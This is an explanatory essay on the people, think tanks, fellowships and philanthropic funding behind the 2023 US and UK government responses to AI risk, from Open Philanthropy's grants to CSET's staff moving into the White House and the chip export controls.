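# The people behind the 2023 government response to AI risk: think tanks, fellowships and expert networks founded before ChatGPT

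## What did governments do about AI risk in 2023, and who was there to help?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and informal agreements through which governments and companies try to steer artificial intelligence. Until 2023 it was a small field. Several governments had published strategies and principles, the European Union was negotiating a law, and researchers at some think tanks and university centres were writing about what more capable systems might do. In the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, national leaders took up the subject. US President Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety, and Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed an initiative on how the world should govern AI.

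Many of the people who advised on this work, drafted it or staffed it had studied AI policy before ChatGPT existed. They came from organisations such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. It is harder to tell how much difference they made. Governments may have been able to respond within months only because these people were ready, or these people may just have been the easiest to call on once presidents and prime ministers had decided to act.

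### The year in dates

- 30 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write and converse. According to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025), it soon set records for the speed of its growth.
- 14 March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably more capable model.
- 29 March 2023. The press began to cover an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) explains, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the count that day.
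- 24 April 2023. British ministers funded a Foundation Model Taskforce, announcing the money in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* (2023). They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September.
- 30 May 2023. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), an American nonprofit published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, by the count of Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.
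- 21 July 2023. Seven American companies, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among them, made the promises listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which include security testing before release. Eight more followed on 12 September, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
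- 13 September 2023. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings between senators and invited executives, researchers and advocates. The last took place on 6 December.
- 18 October 2023. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing. In it the Chinese government called for AI that stays under human control and for an equal right of all countries to develop it.
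- 30 October 2023. Biden signed Executive Order 14110. His special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, told the Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast, that the order used the Defense Production Act, a wartime authority, to make companies hand over the results of safety tests.
- 1–2 November 2023. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks. Nine companies also agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, a progress report by the Taskforce's chair.
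- 8 December 2023. Negotiators for the European Union reached a political agreement on its AI Act.

### The vocabulary

Officials and researchers used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, which might have dangerous capabilities. The term marks a change in what AI policy was about. In the conversation transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan and Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at that Washington think tank, looked back at their own papers from around 2016. The papers were mostly about supervised learning, in which engineers train a system on labelled examples to do one narrow job. Neither man had used the word "transformer", the name of the algorithm underneath today's language models. Someone with years of experience in AI policy could therefore still have a lot to relearn by 2023, so experience is only a rough measure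 of readiness.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition is broader than the statement of May 2023, which mentioned only extinction, because it also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members work on global poverty or animal welfare, but part of the movement gives priority to existential risk, which led some of its donors to take an interest in AI policy well before most politicians did. People outside the movement also worry about existential risk, and several of the best-known signatories of the extinction statement became concerned through their own research on AI.

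Two more terms describe how specialists reach officials. An expert network is a group of people who know one another's work and whom officials tend to consult together, whether or not they share an employer. Allen and Buchanan, a small example, met in about 2016 at the Belfer Center, a security research centre at Harvard, in what Allen calls the era of AI policy "before it was cool". Eight years later, one questioned the other on stage about White House policy. A talent pipeline is a more deliberate arrangement that recruits, trains, pays and places people in policy jobs. Historians will find the influence of pipelines easier to trace because they leave behind budgets and lists of alumni, while a network may leave only acknowledgements in old papers, but this does not mean that pipelines mattered more.

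### Where people stood when the year began

If a minister decided in the spring of 2023 to act on advanced AI, what they could do by the summer depended partly on where the people who understood the technology worked.

Some of the people who helped already worked in government. Buchanan had been a professor at Georgetown and a senior fellow at CSET before he joined the White House in 2021. He was director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, the President's foreign and security policy staff, and became special adviser on AI in June 2023. Nobody had to find him, vet him or explain how the White House works, so he could start at once. An insider can also raise a subject before anyone asks about it.

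Others were outside government but had relevant training and could be reached. Nitarshan Rajkumar was a doctoral student with three years of experience in frontier AI when Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, recruited him. He paused his doctorate and joined her department in April 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report that when its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. That figure calls for some caution, because Hogarth was using the report to recruit, repeatedly inviting readers to apply, and because he counted only researchers. The department had published a white paper on AI regulation in March, so it had officials who worked on AI policy, but it lacked people who had worked on the models.

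The largest group had not worked on the subject before. Ollie Ilott, whom the Taskforce hired as director, had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Earlier, he had led the Cabinet Office team that planned COVID strategy in the pandemic's first year, and had managed officials working on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. Hogarth's account of his career mentions no work on AI. But Ilott knew how to build a team and get decisions made inside the civil service, which a gifted doctoral student might take years to learn.

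Ilott's case suggests that AI specialists were not the only people who made the response possible. The Taskforce apparently needed his kind of knowledge as much as Rajkumar's, and British officials had gained it through the pandemic and Brexit, without help from AI think tanks. Others, such as Paul Christiano, fit none of these descriptions neatly. Christiano, who had co-founded the Alignment Research Center and run OpenAI's language model alignment team, joined the Taskforce's advisory board, so the government could draw on his knowledge without employing him.

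Rajkumar's career suggests one way preparation could matter. Governments can hire quickly only from people who already have the right experience, and someone with three years in frontier AI by 2023 had to have started in about 2020. Between March and June, money could at most have persuaded such a person to change jobs. Rajkumar's presence explains less if hundreds of others could have done the same job than if only five could.

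### Why act, why so fast, and why these measures?

It is hard to say whether specialists "caused" the policies of 2023, because they could have affected whether governments acted, when they acted or which measures they chose, and each possibility requires different evidence. Without the specialists, governments might have acted later, or acted just as quickly but chosen other measures.

Judging whether specialists influenced governments' decision to act requires knowing what governments were doing before ChatGPT, what moved their leaders, and whether countries with few such specialists also acted. American officials were already paying attention to AI before ChatGPT appeared. Buchanan points out that the White House had by then published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles, and imposed controls on the export of advanced chips to China. The National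 Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks six months before the company commitments, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes.

Heads of government may have been different. Buchanan recalls Biden describing a deepfake of himself, which he could not tell from the real thing, as a catalyst. Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament who was helping to steer its AI law, said that Sunak began to warn about AI in earnest only after the open letter of March. Tudorache had a rival approach to defend, and he meant the remark, reported in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), as a criticism. He said everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". If he is right about the timing, public alarm did much to prompt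 Sunak's warnings. But nonprofits organised both open letters, so the alarm did not come entirely from outside the specialists' world.

The US and British governments moved quickly in 2023. The White House brought the heads of four AI companies together in May and announced commitments on 21 July. By then it was already developing an executive order, which Biden signed about fourteen weeks later. In Britain, Hogarth reported that in 11 weeks the Taskforce had grown from one researcher with three years of frontier experience to a team with more than 50 years combined. European policymakers, by contrast, had been working on their law for about five years.

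That comparison is somewhat generous to London and Washington, which moved faster partly because they chose quicker instruments. A president can sign an order alone, and companies can make a voluntary promise as soon as they agree on the wording, while the European law had to go through a parliament and 27 member states. Some of Washington's speed also came from the top. Buchanan says that the President and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told their people early on that they could not move at the usual pace of government. He says elsewhere that government moves much faster when Zients cares about something.

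To show that people already in place added speed on top of this, one would want evidence that they did not have to start the work from scratch. A draft written before the political instruction would be good evidence, as would a comparison between two agencies with the same deadline, only one of which had specialists on staff. A specialist holding a job while things moved quickly is much weaker evidence, because an energetic chief of staff could explain both the specialist's presence and the speed.

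Specialists might be expected to matter most in the choice of measures, because a government can be alarmed about AI without knowing what to do. Sunak and Biden made different choices after the same open letters that spring. Sunak emphasised the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI, created an institute to test models, and declined to "rush to regulate". Biden's order covered bias, displaced workers and national security. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of other forums such as the G7. Critics thought he was courting technology companies while the economy was weak. Either explanation could be true whether or not think tanks influenced the choice.

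The best evidence that outsiders shaped a policy's content is a proposal in an outsider's paper followed by a similar clause in an official draft, ideally with a drafter who says where the clause came from. In one small example, Buchanan credits civil society with the idea behind the transparency reports that companies promised to publish. His account carries some weight because he is crediting others. A resemblance without such testimony is weaker evidence, because several people may have had the same idea or the companies may already have adopted the practice.

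The changing purpose of the British taskforce shows how hard it can be to trace a policy's origins. The AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a draft memo by a group of government advisers from the month after ChatGPT's release, urged the British government to build "national and sovereign capability" in language models. It discussed dangers, including models that could find weaknesses in computer code and exploit them in real time, but largely as a further reason for Britain to have its own models. The taskforce that ministers announced in March 2023 had a similar aim. Tech Monitor reported that its first priority was to advance the country's AI capability. In April the government still put sovereign capability and wide adoption first, with safety alongside.

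By 18 June the emphasis had moved. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), ministers named safety research ahead of the summit as a key focus for the coming months. By September the taskforce described its mission as evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. In between, Rajkumar had arrived, hundreds of people had signed the extinction statement, Sunak had announced a summit on AI safety, and Hogarth had taken the chair. Any of these might explain the shift, and they may well have reinforced one another. Their effects can't be separated from the order of events alone, but dated drafts or a minister's account of whose advice changed the plan might help.

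The episode is also evidence against treating "the experts" as a single group. The AI Council's advisers were already in their posts, knew the subject and offered their help within weeks of ChatGPT's release. If ministers had followed only their advice, Britain might have put most of its effort into a national language model.

Organisations' own statements about their part in the response warrant some scepticism. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* describes 2023 as a moment "for which we have been preparing for years". That is probably true, and it bears on whether GovAI's people were ready when officials asked for help, but it is not evidence of whether officials would have acted differently without that help.

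## Who paid for AI policy careers, and how did outsiders enter government?

The AI policy specialists available to governments in 2023 had needed a salary or scholarship while they gained experience. In Washington, Open Philanthropy often provided the money, directly or through a think tank. It is a grant-maker that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By the end of 2022 it had supported nearly every stage of an AI policy career, from the website where a student first read about the field to a fellowship in a Senate office.

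### From career advice to a government desk

80,000 Hours, a British nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their careers, published guides and job listings that newcomers could use to learn which AI policy jobs existed and how to get them. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants in AI governance, listed this in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) among examples of work that had each probably helped slightly. AI policy was a minor part of the nonprofit's work. Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35% of each grant it gave 80,000 Hours between 2018 and 2020 supported AI governance.

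The next step could be an introductory course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, another British nonprofit, in which small groups meet online to discuss readings on AI safety and governance. Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot about $2 million in June 2022, too late for the grant to give anyone much experience by the following spring.

Research fellowships offered a first job to people who had finished a course. GovAI used a 2020 grant to host two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, according to Open Philanthropy. A larger grant followed in December 2021, and Open Philanthropy wrote that GovAI would use part of it to develop "a talent pipeline for those interested in entering the field". A fellow could leave with publications and with references from people officials might know.

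Think tanks offered longer employment and regular contact with government. Open Philanthropy's page on its founding grant to CSET, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists goals for the centre that include training its staff, students and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community". Several of CSET's first senior staff had worked in intelligence or defence, so junior analysts could learn from them how officials use advice.

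To help people enter government, Open Philanthropy created a Technology Policy Fellowship, which became the Horizon fellowship. According to its 2021 call for applicants, candidates for think tanks and federal agencies trained for eight weeks, at about seven hours a week, and spent a weekend in Washington. Candidates for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks. All of them then had to find an office willing to take them. Open Philanthropy coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers, but those who found no host left the programme.

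The fellowship's first class of 15 started in 2022. Biographies published by Open Philanthropy show that ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Seven of the ten AI fellows went to think tanks, and the other three went into government, one each at the federal cybersecurity agency, a senator's office and a Senate subcommittee. Three AI specialists placed in government before ChatGPT is a small number compared with the 2023 response, although a single well-placed person can matter a good deal.

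The biographies also suggest that few people passed through the stages in order. One AI fellow, Di Cooke, had held a research fellowship at GovAI and worked at a Cambridge centre on existential risk before going to a Washington think tank. Most of the others came from outside such organisations. Max Katz had been an engineer at the chip company NVIDIA, Joseph Keller had lobbied for the American Psychological Association, and Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness. They may have read 80,000 Hours or taken a course without mentioning it in a biography. But on this evidence, the fellowship mainly brought people with technical training into policy, and most of them had got that training outside the pipeline.

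### What Open Philanthropy paid for, and why

The table gives Open Philanthropy's grants to the main organisations that employed, trained or placed people in AI policy. It combines Open Philanthropy's own grant pages with the *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It leaves out technical research on AI safety, general grants to effective altruist groups, and many smaller or more academic AI policy grants.

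| Recipient | Grants to the end of 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019: $55,000,000; January 2021: $8,000,000; August 2021: $38,920,000 | $101,920,000 |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | August 2017: $260,000; September 2018: $400,352; 2020: $116,744 and $24,350; July 2022: $5,149,398 | $5,950,844 |
| Wilson Center | July 2018: $400,000; February 2020: $368,440; June 2020: $496,540; April 2021: $291,214; January 2022: $2,011,251 | $3,567,445 |
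| GovAI | May 2020: $450,000; December 2021: $2,537,600; September 2022: $50,532 | $3,038,132 |
| Technology Policy Fellowship (AI and biosecurity) | January 2022: $2,869,940 | $2,869,940 |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | March 2022: $597,717 | $597,717 |
| Georgetown University, fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy | December 2021: $246,564; December 2022: $239,061 | $485,625 |

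These grants total about $118 million, of which CSET received 86%. The other recipients shared about $16.5 million, and two thirds of that arrived in 2022, so CSET was unusual in having several years of secure funding before ChatGPT. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* notes that Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the largest 2022 grant in April 2024, so the 2022 figure may be a little too high.

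Press accounts give a lower figure for CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports $97 million between 2019 and 2021. That sum seems to leave out the $8 million January 2021 grant and to include a $3.33 million grant for biosecurity research. All the grants total about $105 million.

Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe from what it called transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But it did not know which policies would reduce that risk. Muehlhauser wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might increase it by moving development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", because a policy's effect might be positive or negative.

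He gave a numerical example of why this matters to a donor. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. Another $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000, twice as much as with the first grant.

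A donor who reasons this way will tend to pay for research, training and advice before campaigning for any particular law, and Open Philanthropy mostly did so. But a well-trained adviser can also push for a harmful policy, so paying for people does not remove the uncertainty. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in its reservations about CSET's founding grant, which included the risk that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and so bring about premature regulation.

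Open Philanthropy's funding reflected its own point of view. In 2017 it paid for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, to finish a manuscript on the risks of advanced technology, according to Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security*. The result was *Technology Roulette*, a report for national security officials on the danger of losing control of such technology. Good Ventures says a further grant let him present the argument to officials in person. Open Philanthropy shared his view that these officials thought too much about staying ahead of rivals and too little about accidents. It was also open about wanting influence. Good Ventures writes that one purpose of the Wilson Center's seminars on AI was to "identify and empower one or more influential thinkers" in Washington.

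The later Wilson Center grants addressed the shortage of expertise differently, by teaching staff the government already employed. The core of its *Artificial Intelligence Lab* was a six-week seminar series for congressional and executive branch staff, with sessions on topics such as how neural networks work. Six weeks was too short to make a legislative aide a specialist, but the government kept paying the aide, who might stay in the job for years.

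Muehlhauser took his model of success from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for work on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons, including a report by Ash Carter and others. Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed behind with their aides to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which helped former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. The case shows that a foundation can affect legislation by having an expert ready at the right moment. But Muehlhauser picked a famous success as his inspiration, so the case is weak evidence of how often such grants work.

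Politico reported in March 2022 that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had also indirectly covered the salaries of two people in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described Open Philanthropy's network as "the same playbook".

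The donors used similar methods but stated different concerns. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which urged the United States to stay ahead of China, while Open Philanthropy worried that pursuing superiority would itself cause accidents. Their networks overlapped somewhat, since Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, sat on Schmidt's commission.

### The legal routes into government

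The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow a specialist from a university or nonprofit for up to two years, extendable to four. The specialist remains an employee of that institution while working under the agency's direction, and the agency and the institution agree on who pays.

Ben Buchanan, for example, moved from CSET to the White House in 2021. Georgetown University continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month, according to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained. So the public ultimately paid for his time in the White House. Open Philanthropy's support was less direct, since its money had helped to build CSET.

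People on IPA assignments must obey the main federal conflict-of-interest laws and, depending on the post, file a public or confidential financial report. These laws generally forbid them to work on matters that affect their own financial interests or their employer's. For someone on loan from Georgetown, this covers Georgetown's interests but not the investments of its donors.

This gap helps to explain a dispute over the Biden administration's AI specialists. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz objected that the administration had used the IPA to bring in specialists who might shape policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". They may both have been right, because an official can follow all the rules and still come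 from an institution whose main donor has a stake in the subject.

In congressional fellowships, the donor covers more of the cost. A sponsor pays the fellow, and the host member or committee supervises the work. Open Philanthropy told applicants to expect to draft legislation, prepare for hearings and build coalitions. The House and Senate regulate these arrangements through their own ethics rules. In the Senate, an outsider who works full-time in an office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the same code of conduct as the staff.

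British departments can arrange secondments, in which a person keeps an outside employer but takes instructions from civil servants. The two organisations negotiate who pays, and the department normally asks the person to declare any interests and follow its rules on conduct and confidentiality. Parliamentary committees also hire part-time specialist advisers, who receive a daily fee and declare their interests to the committee. Ministers can also use less formal arrangements, such as the advisory board through which the Frontier AI Taskforce consulted Paul Christiano.

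### What it cost to place a fellow

In its call for applicants, Open Philanthropy promised competitive pay and help with health care and relocation, but it named no salary. It set aside $2,869,940 in grants for the 15 fellows of 2022, an average of about $191,000 in funding per fellow.

That understates the cost of a full year, because some placements were shorter. Four of the 15 were junior fellows, whose first term was six months, and the other 11 had 12-month terms. That adds up to 13 years of work, at about $221,000 a year, which covers pay, training, grants to some of the host organisations and other running costs. As a rough check, Open Philanthropy paid $246,564 for Georgetown's fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy in 2021 and slightly less the year after. If each grant supported one person for one year, the two programmes cost about the same per fellow per year.

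Funding fellows was cheap for a large foundation. CSET's founding grant came to $11 million a year, enough to pay for about 50 of them. Congress could also have paid for the expertise itself, since 100 such fellows would have cost taxpayers about $22 million a year.

### Should a donor with views on policy pay for public staff?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in Politico's investigation that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to the lack of openness. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent. The comparison is useful whatever one thinks of AI risk. Someone who approves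 of donor-funded AI fellows should be able to say whether they would accept the same arrangement from a donor they disliked.

Critics also suspected a financial motive. In 2021 Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the AI company Anthropic, and by 2023 Muehlhauser sat on its board. Some experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported a licensing regime for advanced AI, which the AI researcher Deborah Raji argued would entrench the few companies able to comply. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine answered that such rules would burden the largest developers most, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit, and in 2025 he transferred his stake to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner.

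Profit is unlikely to have been Open Philanthropy's original motive, since it paid for Danzig's report in 2017 and launched CSET in 2019, before Anthropic existed. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but as a grant, and received no shares. This doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because conflict-of-interest rules exist partly so that nobody has to guess at motives.

The selection of fellows seems a more serious problem than profit, because a donor does not need to instruct people who already share its concerns. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute, the nonprofit that took over the fellowship, said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Yet in an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also welcomed ideological diversity in that document,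 and the first class included people who had worked on bias and fairness. Selection most likely affected which subjects had specialists in government offices. Even if fellows disagreed among themselves about AI risk, the offices that took them would hear more about it than they otherwise would have.

Defenders of the fellowships reply that government lacked the expertise and had few other ways to get it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, and attributes this to slow hiring and low pay. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, so it had reason to stress the need, but critics of the network agreed about the shortage. Zwetsloot said that offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that company lobbyists could not overpower them.

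Fellows seem to have been in demand in Congress. Open Philanthropy reported that 100 congressional offices had wanted one of the 30 fellows the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in 2019, and that each fellow of TechCongress, a similar programme, received seven offers in 2020. These figures probably overstate how much offices valued the help, since the fellows cost them little or nothing.

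Congress could also have paid for its own specialists at modest cost, instead of relying on donors or lobbyists for expertise. But it had not done so by 2023, and an office that turned down a fellow that year could not count on finding a publicly paid expert instead. Skaggs's demand for full disclosure was a more practical remedy in the short run. It would have let senators and voters take into account who paid a fellow's salary, though it would not have changed which fields donors chose to support.

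## How did a Georgetown think tank come to supply White House staff?

CSET received far more of Open Philanthropy's money than any other AI policy organisation, and its founding director joined the White House little more than two years after it opened. Several of his colleagues went into government at about the same time. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, they had spent well over a year making AI policy, mostly through work on computer chips and competition with China.

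### A think tank for security officials

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had previously led IARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the American intelligence services. He had also co-chaired the task force that wrote the federal government's 2016 plan for AI research. CSET's short biography, *Jason Matheny*, also lists work at Oxford University, the World Bank and a centre for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy thought nobody else combined such experience of government with so much attention to the risks of new technology, and believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good.

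When Georgetown University announced the centre in 2019, Matheny said that demand for analysis of AI policy had "grown much faster than the supply". The founding grant of $55 million over five years was meant to increase that supply, and Georgetown expected it to create the country's largest centre on AI and policy.

Open Philanthropy's grant page describes seven members of the founding team besides Matheny, four of whom had held government posts. William Hannas had followed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Jamie Baker, a former judge, had served at the National Security Council (NSC), and Dewey Murdick had been a senior scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI. None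 of the other six biographies mentions either organisation.

CSET's researchers tried to answer policy questions with data. The centre employs both data scientists and policy analysts, and its *Who We Are* reports nearly 60 datasets on emerging technology. It also runs a translation service. In its annual report, CSET (2023) counted 510 translated documents, mostly Chinese, of which it had published 192. The translations include China's 14th Five-Year Plan, so American officials who couldn't read Chinese could check what Beijing had written.

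CSET called its work nonpartisan and wrote for people in government. Its staff gave more than 300 briefings in 2023. If they were nearly as busy in earlier years, many officials would have met a CSET researcher before they needed to hire one. Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, said the centre's funding let researchers choose important topics without having to meet short-term project targets.

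In 2021 CSET announced a further $42 million from Open Philanthropy. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports.

In 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for the centre if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support five months later. So the funder, at least, had come to think that the centre could do without him.

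### Who left, and when

Tarun Chhabra was the first to move from CSET to the White House. By 16 February 2021 he was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, according to a Wall Street Journal article listed in CSET's *In Biden World, Economic Policy Is National Security Policy* (2021).

Matheny followed in March. MeriTalk's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists the three posts he held at once: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, the NSC's coordinator for the same subjects, and a deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024) calls him the administration's "go-to guy" on how advances in technology affected national security. He left in June 2022.

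Ben Buchanan also arrived in 2021. At CSET he had directed the CyberAI Project, which studied how AI would change hacking and defence against it. His first White House title seems to have been assistant director of OSTP, the title given in an author's note on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The New Fire*, which he wrote with Andrew Imbrie. According to the same note, Imbrie, a senior fellow at CSET, had taken leave to serve in the State Department. Buchanan later moved to the NSC.

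Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow, became director for technology and national security at the NSC. His portfolio covered semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. He was still at CSET when he testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about competition with China. CSET reported the testimony alongside news from March 2021. Buchanan counts him among the people who arrived at the White House in 2021.

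Andrew Lohn is the only confirmed White House recruit from CSET who joined after ChatGPT's release. He was NSC director for emerging technology in 2023, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026). He served on loan from CSET, according to CSET's *Andrew Lohn*, and has since returned.

That makes five people in the White House and one at the State Department. CSET said in 2021 that former staff were also working in Congress and elsewhere in government, so the total is higher.

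Some of the six had closer ties to CSET than others. Matheny ran it, and Khan and Lohn were on its research staff. Buchanan directed a CSET project while teaching at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. Chhabra was closer to an affiliate. CSET's *Tarun Chhabra* notes that he was also a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an older Washington think tank, where he helped direct work on China's growing influence.

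Chhabra also knew how the White House worked before he joined CSET. He had served on the NSC staff from 2015 to 2017, according to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*. He spent the Trump years at Brookings and CSET, then returned under President Biden. Washington officials have long worked at think tanks while their party is out of power, and the administration would probably have wanted Chhabra and Matheny back even if CSET had not existed.

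CSET may have made more difference to Khan and Buchanan. Khan had studied physics and practised intellectual property law at technology companies, and his biographies list no government job before the NSC. Buchanan had studied AI policy since about 2015, but he says he came to the White House imagining that someone, perhaps the president, makes a decision "and then it all happens". CSET gave both men time to develop technology policies and put them alongside colleagues who were about to take senior posts.

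### The commission on AI

While he ran CSET, Matheny had another route to officials through his seat on Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. The commission published its final report in early March 2021. By 9 March Matheny had joined the administration, according to CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021).

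A commission's recommendations can be useful to a new administration because they carry more authority than a think tank's paper. In this case, one of the people who had approved the recommendations was now in a position to act on them. The commission had also cited CSET's research in its reports and presented the final one jointly with CSET.

It is harder to say how much of the commission's text came from CSET. A citation shows that the drafters knew a paper, but they could have reached the same recommendation without it. The commission also had its own chairman and a mandate from Congress, so CSET can't take credit for everything the two agreed on. There is better evidence of a link through people, but Matheny is the only example among the six movers.

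### The work on chips

Buchanan described what the group did next in two interviews, one with CSIS in December 2024 and one for the ChinaTalk podcast *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025.

The idea behind the work predates the Biden administration. In 2020 Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve as developers use more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released that May, seemed to confirm them. That summer Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should shift its focus from data to computing power in its competition with China.

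Governments could also restrict computing power. The supply chain for the most advanced chips ran through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Khan had mapped this chain at CSET, and one of his papers, summarised in CSET's *Saif Khan*, found that America and its allies had "significant leverage". He said in China Tech Threat's *Summarizing CSET on Security Without Collateral Damage* that policymakers had to understand both the regulations and the technology for controls to hit their targets without needless damage.

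At the White House, Buchanan and Khan worked on the problem with Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. They took their case to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who Buchanan says gave them "a lot of rope" while COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied almost everyone else. Other agencies then reviewed the details. In September 2022 Sullivan said publicly that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in computing. On 7 October the administration restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI and the equipment used to make those chips. Japan and the Netherlands later restricted equipment sales too.

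This is unusually good evidence that think tank researchers influenced a policy. Several of them published the reasoning in 2019 and 2020, and some then argued for it inside government. Buchanan is describing his own success, but the publication dates support his account, and he readily credits others. Even so, some kind of control might have come without the group. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, pointed out that the Biden administration had adopted some of the Trump administration's tools against China and taken them further.

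The specialists got some things wrong. In hindsight, Buchanan would have based the 2022 limits on performance density, a measure the government adopted only in 2023. He would also have acted earlier on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that the controls did not cover until December 2024.

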